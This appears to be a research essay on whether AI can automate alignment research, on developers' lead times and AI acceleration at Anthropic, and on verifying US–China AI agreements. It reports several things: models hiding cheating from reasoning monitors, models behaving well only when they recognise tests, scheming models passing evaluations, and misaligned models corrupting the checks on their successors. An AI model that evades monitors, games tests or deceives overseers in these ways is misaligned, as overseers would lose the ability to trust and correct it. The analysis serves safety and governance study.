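The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' two papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But they abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Neither agent started again when the work was going badly, although both had more than half their budget left.

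A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two questions are still a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They plan to repeat the test with stronger models.

Both questions were what Carlsmith calls normal science, which he expects AI to manage before conceptual research. So in mid-2026, AI was still failing at the first stage of his plan unless people reduced the problem to a score. The failure was at least easy to see. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code themselves and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make the papers look better. An AI researcher that does poor work but reports it honestly will delay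 a company without misleading it. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about what happens when the work becomes convincing.

### Whether checking is really easier

The same experiment offers some support for the view that checking research is easier than producing it. The agents had a copy of the model review each draft, and it never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the stricter AI reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

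Human reviewers are not a very reliable standard either. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they reached different decisions on roughly a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Human reviewers would also have much more to read. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) reports that its AI agents produced results faster than the research team could review them. Another project generated 86 papers, and human reviewers read only 33 of them.

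Software can do part of this work. A program can check every step of a mathematical proof, and AI agents can rerun calculations that human reviewers rarely have time to repeat. *Beyond the Text* (2026) proposes a system that compares the claims in an AI-written paper with its code and then tries to reproduce the results. These checks would catch misreported experiments. But a valid proof can still prove the wrong thing. If a company asks for a proof that its model is honest, somebody has to decide whether the formula in the proof matches what people mean by honesty.

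Another problem with testing the AI researchers themselves is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation partly because they think it is becoming infeasible to hide one from capable models. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training that made a model better at recognising tests, since the model might then behave well only when tested.

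Companies also read the reasoning that models write out before they answer. According to Bowkis and colleagues, misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models state their intentions in this reasoning. This may not last. Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its reasoning, and the model went on cheating without mentioning it. In another experiment, a model's written reasoning didn't match how it had reached its answer. These experiments suggest that a company can damage this check by training a model to make its reasoning look better, but they don't measure how quickly written reasoning is becoming less reliable across the industry.

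### Six generations of models

A company on the research route would have to make this judgement many times. Suppose it builds six generations of models, each with a 5% chance of an alignment failure nobody detects. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%.

Failures would not be independent, because each model helps to judge its successor. If the third model is misaligned, the fourth has more than a 5% chance of failure. The 74% chance that nothing goes wrong stays the same, but the other 26% of cases become worse. If failures were independent, the model after a misaligned one would probably be sound and might discover the mistake. But if a misaligned model corrupts the research on its successor, the company might never have a sound model again.

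The risk may also rise as models become more capable and their work becomes harder to check. If the risk of failure started at 5% and grew by two percentage points with each generation, the chance of no failure over six generations would be about 53%.

The chance of avoiding any failure can be higher when the models' failures share a cause. If the only danger is a single flaw in the company's method that affects either all six models or none, the company faces the 5% risk only once and has a 95% chance of no failure.

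Shared causes of error are more dangerous when they affect the checks on a single model. Suppose each new model has a 25% chance of being misaligned, and the company runs three tests, each of which misses a misaligned model one time in five. The company repairs every failure it finds. If the tests make independent mistakes, all three miss a misaligned model one time in 125. The chance of an undetected failure is then 0.2% for each model, and the chance of getting through six generations without one is about 99%.

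If all three tests depend on the same mistaken assumption, they could always miss the same models. The chance of an undetected failure would then be 5% for each model, and the chance of none in six generations would be back to 74%. A model that passes all three tests looks the same to the company whether or not the tests share a mistaken assumption. Bowkis and colleagues fear that people will miss this kind of shared error when they combine many research results.

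Better checks make a large difference if they really do catch what the others miss:

| Chance of an undetected failure in each generation | Chance of no failure in six generations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 2.5% | 86% |
| 1% | 94% |

A new test that caught half of the failures the others missed would move the company from the second row to the third, but even a much more accurate test might not move it at all if it had the same blind spot as the others. The company could also get the same 86% by building only three generations with a 5% risk each. But each model would then have to judge a successor much more capable than itself, so the risk at each step would probably be higher.

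These percentages are not measurements, and nobody knows whether the real risk in each generation is nearer 1% or 50%. The 74% is the chance of avoiding undetected failures, some of which might be minor or might be ones people could survive.

### What would settle the question

Researchers can test how well people and AI together detect bad safety research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team put errors into research papers and another look for them with AI's help. They also suggest giving people problems that are outside their expertise but that experts have already solved, and measuring how much AI helps them judge proposed solutions. Researchers could also have AI forecast groups of related events to see whether it can combine evidence that isn't independent.

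Researchers could also extend the method that Kirgis and colleagues used by giving agents unpublished alignment questions, including conceptual ones, and mixing the agents' papers with good and bad papers by people. AI reviewers would have to accept the good papers as well as reject the bad ones, and the graders wouldn't know which papers AI had written.

If AI helped reviewers find nearly all the serious errors, even in arguments that no experiment could test, that would strengthen the case for the research route where it is now weakest. But if reviewers became more confident while missing as many errors as before, more capable AI researchers would make the problem worse by producing more work that people wrongly believed.

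Such experiments need problems with known answers, so they can directly show only how AI performs at about the level of human experts. That covers much of what Carlsmith needs, since he wants AI researchers at that level first. The experiments wouldn't satisfy the MIRI researchers, because a scheming model could behave well in all of them. To answer that objection, researchers would need a reliable way to tell what a model is trying to do without relying on its behavior. They could try any such method on deliberately misaligned models, as OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to do with its tests, and repeat the trial with each more capable generation.

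## How much time a leading developer would have

Testing each new generation of AI researchers takes time, and a company that stops to do it gives its rivals a chance to catch up. No agreement holds those rivals back on the research route. Even if AI can do trustworthy safety research, the leading company has to finish enough of it before somebody less careful builds an equally dangerous system.

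### Fitting the work into the lead

Whether it can do so depends on three quantities:

lead × speed-up of safety research ≥ years of work at human pace

The right-hand side is the time today's researchers would need, without AI, to make the next systems safe. If a company has a six-month lead and AI makes safety research ten times faster, the company can do five years' worth of work before anyone catches up. The research route can then succeed if the problem would take people four years, but if it would take them twenty, the company needs a longer lead or faster research.

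A tenfold speed-up is hard to reach if AI can't accelerate every part of the work. A training run may take weeks however quickly AI systems plan it, and people may insist on reading the most important results themselves. If a fifth of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes ten times faster, a year's work takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 years, an overall speed-up of about 3.6. The six-month lead then yields about 1.8 years' worth of work instead of five.

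| Lead | Work done if AI speeds up everything tenfold | Work done if a fifth can't be accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 1.8 years |
| 12 months | 10 years | 3.6 years |
| 24 months | 20 years | 7.1 years |

Faster AI researchers wouldn't help much with this problem. If they did their part of the work 100 times faster than humans instead of ten times, the six-month lead would yield 2.4 years' worth of work, and even infinitely fast ones would yield only 2.5. The company would gain more by cutting the slow part from a fifth of the work to a tenth, which would yield 2.6 years' worth at the tenfold speed. This is a good argument for the preparation that Clymer recommends to Magma, since the company can do some of the slow work before it starts to use up its lead.

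If a fifth of the work stayed at its old speed, Clymer's eight months of research at ten times the normal pace would be worth about 2.4 years of ordinary research, instead of more than six. The fifth is only an illustration, but it shows how much his example depends on AI speeding up all of the work.

### How long the leads are

Amodei, the MIRI researchers and ChinaTalk all put the American lead over China at about six months to a year. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is longer than Amodei's estimate, especially if it is measured by how long Chinese companies would take to get far beyond the point where the Americans stopped. Catching up is easier than going further, because the leader has already shown which methods work. ChinaTalk puts the lead at 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could no longer follow American work, which also suggests that they would progress more slowly without a leader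 to copy.

At a speed-up of 3.6, a six-month lead is equivalent to 1.8 years of safety work, and a 14-month lead to about four years. Lifland doesn't think that is enough. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two of calendar time from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even allowing for companies' plans to accelerate safety research with AI.

A company also has to watch its American competitors, whose positions can change quickly. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024 and led for a while. Anthropic's models began improving faster about a year later and have since taken the lead, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts.

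Such changes in speed make a lead less secure than its length suggests. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, measured by the leader's own rate of progress. If the second company doubles its speed to twice the leader's, it catches up in six months even if the leader maintains its speed. If the leader pauses, the second company catches up in three months.

Outsiders can see only the models that companies release. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and it used such models in its own research. By the end of November it had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times. Comparing public products could therefore understate Anthropic's lead or overlook a competitor's unreleased model. A company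 deciding whether its lead is long enough for a six-month pause might misjudge that lead by six months or more.

Any lead depends partly on secrets. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company wouldn't publish exactly what was speeding up its research, partly because that would give others "a roadmap" to go faster (reprinted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If he is right, a leak could suddenly shorten the lead. The theft of a model's weights would be worse, because the thief would have the leader's AI researchers as well as its methods. Openly released models also limit how long a lead can last. Once one of them can automate research, anyone with enough chips can use it, and nobody can recall the copies.

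### What METR found at Anthropic

The condition also depends on how much AI accelerates research. The best evidence so far comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the compute used in training, and staff survey results, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The finding covers only tasks with a clear standard of success. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and its team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

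Much of the published case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic was making about two years of progress per year, measured at the earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up is also very uncertain.

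Anthropic had been more cautious in its public report in August, which acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

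In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz recounts how later estimates of the acceleration rose quickly, from 1.5 or more to 1.7 in documents published with new models, and then to 1.9 in METR's estimate. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the data, so it doesn't show that research sped up between the two estimates. Mowshowitz also reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

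In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

People were still doing the most important work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic was therefore well short of having a superhuman AI researcher.

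None of these figures measures safety research. If AI had doubled the speed of safety research too, a six-month lead would now be worth a year of work at the old pace, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would make it worth between eight and 18 months. Safety research could be gaining more than that, if Redwood Research is right that extra labour helps it more than it helps capabilities research. It could also be gaining less, because much of the conceptual work in alignment is "messy", meaning that nobody can grade it automatically. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's estimate may not hold for messy tasks even in capabilities research.

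### Why other measures give much larger numbers

Some measurements from the same company suggest a far greater effect from AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In informal polls in October, employees using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive.

Anthropic says that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. Programming is also only part of research. Kwa (2026) estimates from the code figure that a researcher's total output has more than doubled. The calculation allows for a range of assumptions, from extra code being nearly useless unless the researcher also does more of everything else, to code being able to replace other work.

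All of Kwa's versions give a gain of more than two. But they assume that each line of code is as useful and as concise as a line written before 2025, which may be false if AI writes longer programs than people do. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into answering them. A survey by METR (2026) gives another reason for caution. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew earlier studies had found that people overestimated how much AI helped them.

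| What the estimate measures | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times |
| Anthropic employees' opinion of their own productivity | About 12 times |
| A researcher's total output, inferred from the code | More than 2 times |
| Value of survey respondents' work, by their own estimate | 2 times |
| Rate at which Anthropic's benchmark scores rise | 1.9 times |

These numbers can differ without contradicting one another. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may spend the afternoon waiting for chips to run it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's for this, in which progress in software is proportional to

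labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour became 12 times more productive and compute stayed the same, progress would be only about 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55). Similarly, a company whose staff each did about 3.5 times as much, with no more compute, could be improving its models only twice as fast.

The last row of the table is closest to what the lead-time condition requires, because it measures research results rather than how busy the researchers are. The company would still need a comparable measure for safety, but nobody has an index of alignment that rises steadily from one model to the next.

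### Other explanations for the speed-up

A company can improve faster for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested two possible reasons for the jump in Anthropic's results in early 2026. The company might have been catching up after a slow period, or it might have used an unusual amount of compute on one very large model, which it couldn't keep doing at the same rate. Todd didn't think at the time that AI was making Anthropic's researchers three times as fast.

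METR has since ruled out one version of this with some confidence, because the compute Anthropic used for training had not been growing faster than before. But METR says its estimate could be too high, partly because the start may have been unusually slow.

The comparison with OpenAI makes that possibility more plausible. In 2024 companies began using reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled around then, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, and it may have been benefiting from the same kind of training later than OpenAI did. On this reading, each company has sped up once, and nostalgebraist points out that the industry's overall rate has also doubled only once.

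METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new rate if the gains came mainly from reasoning training, but should rise faster still as AI assistants improve if their help is the main cause. METR says some growth rates had recently increased further, which favours AI assistance, but outsiders can't check how strong this evidence is because of Anthropic's redactions.

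Tadepalli accepts that AI has made Anthropic's researchers more productive but thinks METR gives AI too much credit. More productive researchers have more ideas to test, so the company would want to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments is separate. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the rate of progress, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. If the same split applied to METR's 80%, AI labour would account for 44% of the acceleration, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is less than half.

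His argument relies on Anthropic having increased its research compute in step with its AI labour. If it did, a company on the research route would speed up its safety research only about 3.5 times with ten times the labour and no more chips, and would need about 66 times the labour for a tenfold speed-up. To reach that speed, it would have to move chips as well as AI researchers into safety, or choose safety work that needs few experiments. Tadepalli also says his result supports restricting research compute, as Lifland proposes, because a cap would then hold back much of the acceleration.

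### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

AI research could keep getting faster even if nobody built another data centre. Better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, which then find even better algorithms. Both the AI Futures Project and Davidson's team at Forethought have modelled this loop. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models of automated research, many years of progress happen within months.

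Discoveries also tend to become harder as researchers make the easier ones. The outcome depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of making discoveries, which economists describe as the returns to research effort.

Suppose AI already does all the research, and each doubling in the efficiency of its software doubles the amount of AI labour. If each doubling in efficiency takes 30% more research than the last, it takes 65% as long, because twice as much labour is working on it. But if experiments need compute, and the amount of compute stays fixed, twice the labour does only 1.46 times as much research in the same time, according to Greenblatt's formula. Each doubling in efficiency then takes 89% as long as the one before.

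If every doubling takes 60% more research than the last, compute decides whether progress speeds up at all. These are the times for four successive doublings, when the first takes a year:

| Extra research needed for each doubling | Is compute a bottleneck? | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 12, 7.8, 5.1, 3.3 |
| 30% | Yes | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.4 |
| 60% | No | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 |
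| 60% | Yes | 12, 13.1, 14.3, 15.7 |

In the last row, progress slows down even though AI has completely automated research, because discoveries get harder more quickly than AI labour can compensate. In practice, companies also keep buying chips, which would speed up progress in every row. The AI Futures Project's estimates suggest this speedup would be large.

It is still unclear which row is closest to reality. In July 2026, METR's Whitfill and Cunningham published a note on a paper about whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. METR says a large acceleration at Anthropic would have surprised it in advance, because it expected diminishing returns and a dependence on growing compute to hold progress back. It then found no sign of a serious shortage of ideas, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view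 of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its latest view.

Anthropic's experience so far doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Giving every researcher a good assistant produces one large improvement. Research keeps accelerating only if each new assistant helps so much more than the last that the next improvement arrives sooner. Anthropic was also adding compute, so its record can't show what AI labour would achieve with a fixed amount of it.

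Some observers expect the acceleration to continue anyway. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. If the trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The trend is based on only months of data from one company, and the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest.

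### What a fast takeoff does to a lead

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating research to far outperforming people. Supporters of international governance and supporters of safety-focused acceleration can both cite a fast takeoff in their favor. The leading developer reaches the fast period first and pulls further ahead of its rivals, which seems to give it more time for safety. But each mistake or delay in reacting also does more harm.

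Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its rival, and each company's research becomes ten times faster as soon as AI automates it. The leader reaches that point on January 1 and keeps improving its models for another month. In that month it makes as much progress as it used to make in ten, while the rival makes one month's worth. By February 1 the gap has grown from six months of progress at the old rate to 15.

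If the leader now stops, it has six months to spend on safety, even though its lead looks like 15 months. The rival automates its own research on July 1, makes the next ten months of progress in a single month and catches up on August 1. The leader would also have had six months if it had stopped on January 1, so more than doubling the capability gap has given it no extra time.

The extra month of progress could still be useful. The leader would have better AI researchers for those six months, which is why Greenblatt and Clymer think a company should pause late. The leader might use these AI researchers to protect other people's computers, or it might earn enough from its models to buy more chips. The pause would be longer if the rival had too little compute to accelerate as much. A rival that sped up only fivefold would need until September 1 to catch up. But if the rival stole the leader's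 model in February, most of the lead would be gone.

A fast takeoff also leaves less time to notice that something is wrong. At ten times the present speed, a company that takes two weeks to understand a warning sign makes five months' worth of progress in that time. If AI would be useful for safety but not yet able to take over for a year at today's pace, that period would last about five weeks at ten times the pace. A company could extend it only by stopping further AI development, and would have to recognise in time that the period had begun. Amodei's proposed waiting period would make that easier, though in Lifland's modelling it would delay full automation by only about two months.

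A slow takeoff gives people more time to react, but it doesn't lengthen the leader's lead. If research sped up gradually over several years, a rival six months behind would get each new capability about six months later, and the leader's AI would never be far ahead of the rival's. The leader would have more chances to find its own mistakes, but it would be less able to deal with other developers' mistakes.

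## Whether rival governments could make and keep an agreement

If a company's lead lasts only months, it can't spend several years on safety unless its rivals slow down too. Governments would have to agree to a slowdown, check whether everyone was complying, and stop anyone who wasn't. Many doubts about whether they would agree at all come from history.

### Giving up a powerful technology

Advanced AI would be useful to armies as well as researchers. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager argue in *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* that major powers have given up powerful military technologies only when they had a ready substitute. The bans on chemical and biological weapons fit this pattern, because the nuclear powers that signed them could still threaten enemies with more destructive weapons. Superintelligence has no obvious substitute.

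Governments have also broken such promises. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge bioweapons programme for many years. In an essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith blames this on the lack of effective verification.

Supporters of an agreement can reply that superintelligence might destroy the country that built it. A government that gives up nerve gas loses a weapon it knows how to use, but nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. Plan A also requires less than the historical argument assumes, because the United States and China would keep improving their AI under a shared limit. Cold War treaties similarly limited missiles without abolishing them. The historical argument is stronger against MIRI's proposed halt, although countries could still use the AI they already had.

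Carlsmith thinks people judge the chances of an agreement too much by present politics, which could change once AI has visibly transformed their lives. As an example of what governments can do, he cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who note that the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. But the Allies were already under attack, whereas the danger from superintelligence is still a forecast.

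### When slowing down pays

People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter will stay if he expects the others to, and otherwise will chase a hare.

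In Carlsmith's example, a country that builds superintelligence first has a 50% chance of causing human extinction. The chance is 60% if its rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government gives a value of 100 to a world it leads, 75 to a world that neither country dominates, 50 to a world its rival leads and 0 to extinction. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first. The government can then expect these results:

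| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government slows down | 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 |
| Government races | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 35 |

The government does better by slowing down if its rival does, and by racing if its rival races. With these numbers, it should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 46% likely to do the same. Good verification could raise its confidence above that level. But Carlsmith warns that a government that assumes its rival will cheat may race, and so give the rival a reason to race too.

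The game becomes a true prisoner's dilemma if the government thinks the danger is small. Suppose it puts the chance of extinction at 5% if it builds superintelligence first, 6% if its rival does and 1% if neither rushes. If the rival slows down, racing is then worth 95 and slowing down 74. If the rival races, racing is worth 71 and slowing down 47. Both governments would still slightly prefer neither racing to both racing, but each would want to cheat whatever the other did. Only a strong threat of punishment could hold such an agreement together.

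Reaching a deal depends heavily on whether leaders in both countries believe the danger is large. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government whose leaders don't believe this might race regardless, and might not want even a deal that bound everyone.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump visited China in May 2026, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on a dialogue about AI between their governments. In September the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to China. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips.

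When Xi visited Washington later that month, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which are almost identical. In both, the countries agree to hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China's State Council used "AI". The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the State Council said "in November 2026". Neither passage mentions limits on training, compute or research.

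In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the US and Chinese governments might alert each other when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. Before the channel could function, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Using the channel could also prepare them for a wider agreement, because their technical staff would be used to exchanging sensitive reports. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

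Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. The dialogue's aims included sharing best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on November 19. Press accounts of the summit don't mention the separate exchange between officials due that month, so it is unclear whether it took place.

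The most definite result was about military AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also said it would be good to have at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

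Trump told the same summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* contrasts this with Xi's call for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled. That week the American government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad, and Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

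The talks show that both governments regard some AI accidents as a shared problem. Plan A would require the United States to go much further and let China catch up, which the American government is currently trying to prevent.

### Checking chips and data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how rival governments that agreed to limit training could check on each other, assuming that a government with ample resources might try to cheat. The paper proposes tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres, which could be hard to do. Several small data centres can also train one model together, so a cheating government wouldn't need a large one.

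Each government would declare its chips. Inspectors would visit the data centres to count them and install cameras so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. They would also monitor the factories that make new ones. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. Inspectors could miss chips hidden before the first count or smuggled out of a factory.

Chips could also report their own locations. A chip would exchange messages with servers around the world, and the response times would show the farthest it could be from each server. Inspectors could check its location without entering the building. But each chip would identify itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Chips would need better protection against tampering before rival governments could rely on this.

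A data centre would keep a record of the work its chips did, and inspectors would confirm enough of it to show that too few chip-hours remained for a banned training run. They could repeat some of the declared work and compare the results. To do this without exposing secrets, they would need a data centre that both countries trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a data centre's computing time. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size would take one H100 about 280,000 hours at full rated speed. A data centre with 10,000 such chips has 7.2 million chip-hours a month. If inspectors could account for 98% of those hours, the remaining 2% would be enough for a banned training run in about two months.

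Inspectors could instead try to recognise training from outside, for example by how much power the chips use. A government could probably disguise its power use, so Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the connections between chips. They suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when training a model together. Companies could build this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

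A group of 128 H100s could reach MIRI's limit on training in about three months without connecting to other groups of chips. Limiting connections between groups would therefore work better for an agreement that allowed larger training runs. Such a restriction also wouldn't stop a company from running automated researchers, and a government might most want to limit that use of AI once AI could do the research itself.

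A more ambitious approach would put a secure processor beside each chip. The processor could take snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control the chip's connections to other chips. Tampering with the enclosure would destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

Governments might want to test each other's models without seeing how they work. Some Nvidia chips can already run code in a protected area, where both sides could approve the test without either seeing the other's secrets. But these chips may not withstand an attack by a government, and inspectors would have to make sure they were testing the model the company actually used. Even then, a test might not reveal a dangerous property.

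Inspectors could question researchers and encourage them to report violations. Interviews and whistleblowing can reveal activity that counting chips would not, such as secret work on algorithms. Governments have used both methods in other fields and could use them now. They would be less effective against a small group of loyal researchers, or in a country where a whistleblower's family would be in danger.

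Governments would also use satellites, intercepted messages and spies, which need no permission from the other side. They might notice a new power line or a missing shipment of chips. Algorithm research is harder to spot because it can take place in an ordinary office. A government that caught a violator might be unable to convince others without revealing its source, which would make joint punishment harder.

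Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to start very soon. When the two wrote in late 2024, most of the technical methods were still years from use, but inspectors with physical access could often take the place of those methods. Rival governments would therefore have to admit far more inspectors at first than they might need to later.

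### Approving the next model

An agreement that lets AI improve also needs somebody to decide when the next step is safe. Within one country, a company can show its methods to a regulator that keeps them secret from competitors, as aircraft makers do to get a new plane approved. Carlsmith doubts that either the United States or China would trust an international body to keep such secrets. Some of the body's staff might work for the other government, which could pass what it learned to a hidden project.

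Plan A deals with this problem by requiring companies to publish their methods. Carlsmith expects the leading country's security officials to strongly resist this requirement, because their country would lose its advantage in algorithms and wouldn't get it back if the agreement collapsed. MIRI's proposed halt avoids the problem as long as nobody asks for permission to build something more capable. MIRI proposes ending the halt with a single international project, which would bring the problem back unless the countries were by then willing to share everything.

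### Covert projects

Chip counts will probably miss some chips, and better algorithms make each of those more useful. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the legal projects stand still, a covert project with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 3.3 halvings to catch up. The same calculation gives these times for smaller projects:

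| Covert project's compute, as a share of the leader's | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.1% | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |

*Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could hide chips amounting to 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's compute. No single developer has all the rest, so the hidden chips could be a several times larger percentage of the leading developer's compute, which would let a covert project catch up sooner.

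Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a pause cut back research and experiments, unless a covert project used AI to automate its research. Under Plan A, the legal projects would also keep improving until 2035, so a covert project would have to improve more to catch up with them.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a determined government could suppress algorithm research at home, since governments already ban some research on pathogens and chemical weapons. Checking that another government wasn't secretly sponsoring such research would be much harder. To be highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing it, governments would need surveillance that he finds much scarier than chip monitoring. Without that confidence, each might keep a secret project going in case the other had one, and the race would continue in algorithms even though both had stopped building data centres.

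Still, he thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years. The coalition could lower the limit on compute as algorithms improve.

### Stopping a violator in time

Catching a violator helps only if someone can stop it before it finishes. This is the central problem in Forethought's critique of Plan A, which argues that the plan would prevent runaway AI progress at first but let compute build up, making any later runaway much faster. Davidson estimates that with the extra compute, a year's worth of runaway progress would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

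Suppose inspectors needed three days to notice a violation and a government needed two more to decide what to do. When the response began, a violator in 2033 would be about a third of the way to superintelligence, while one in 2040 would have reached it on the first day.

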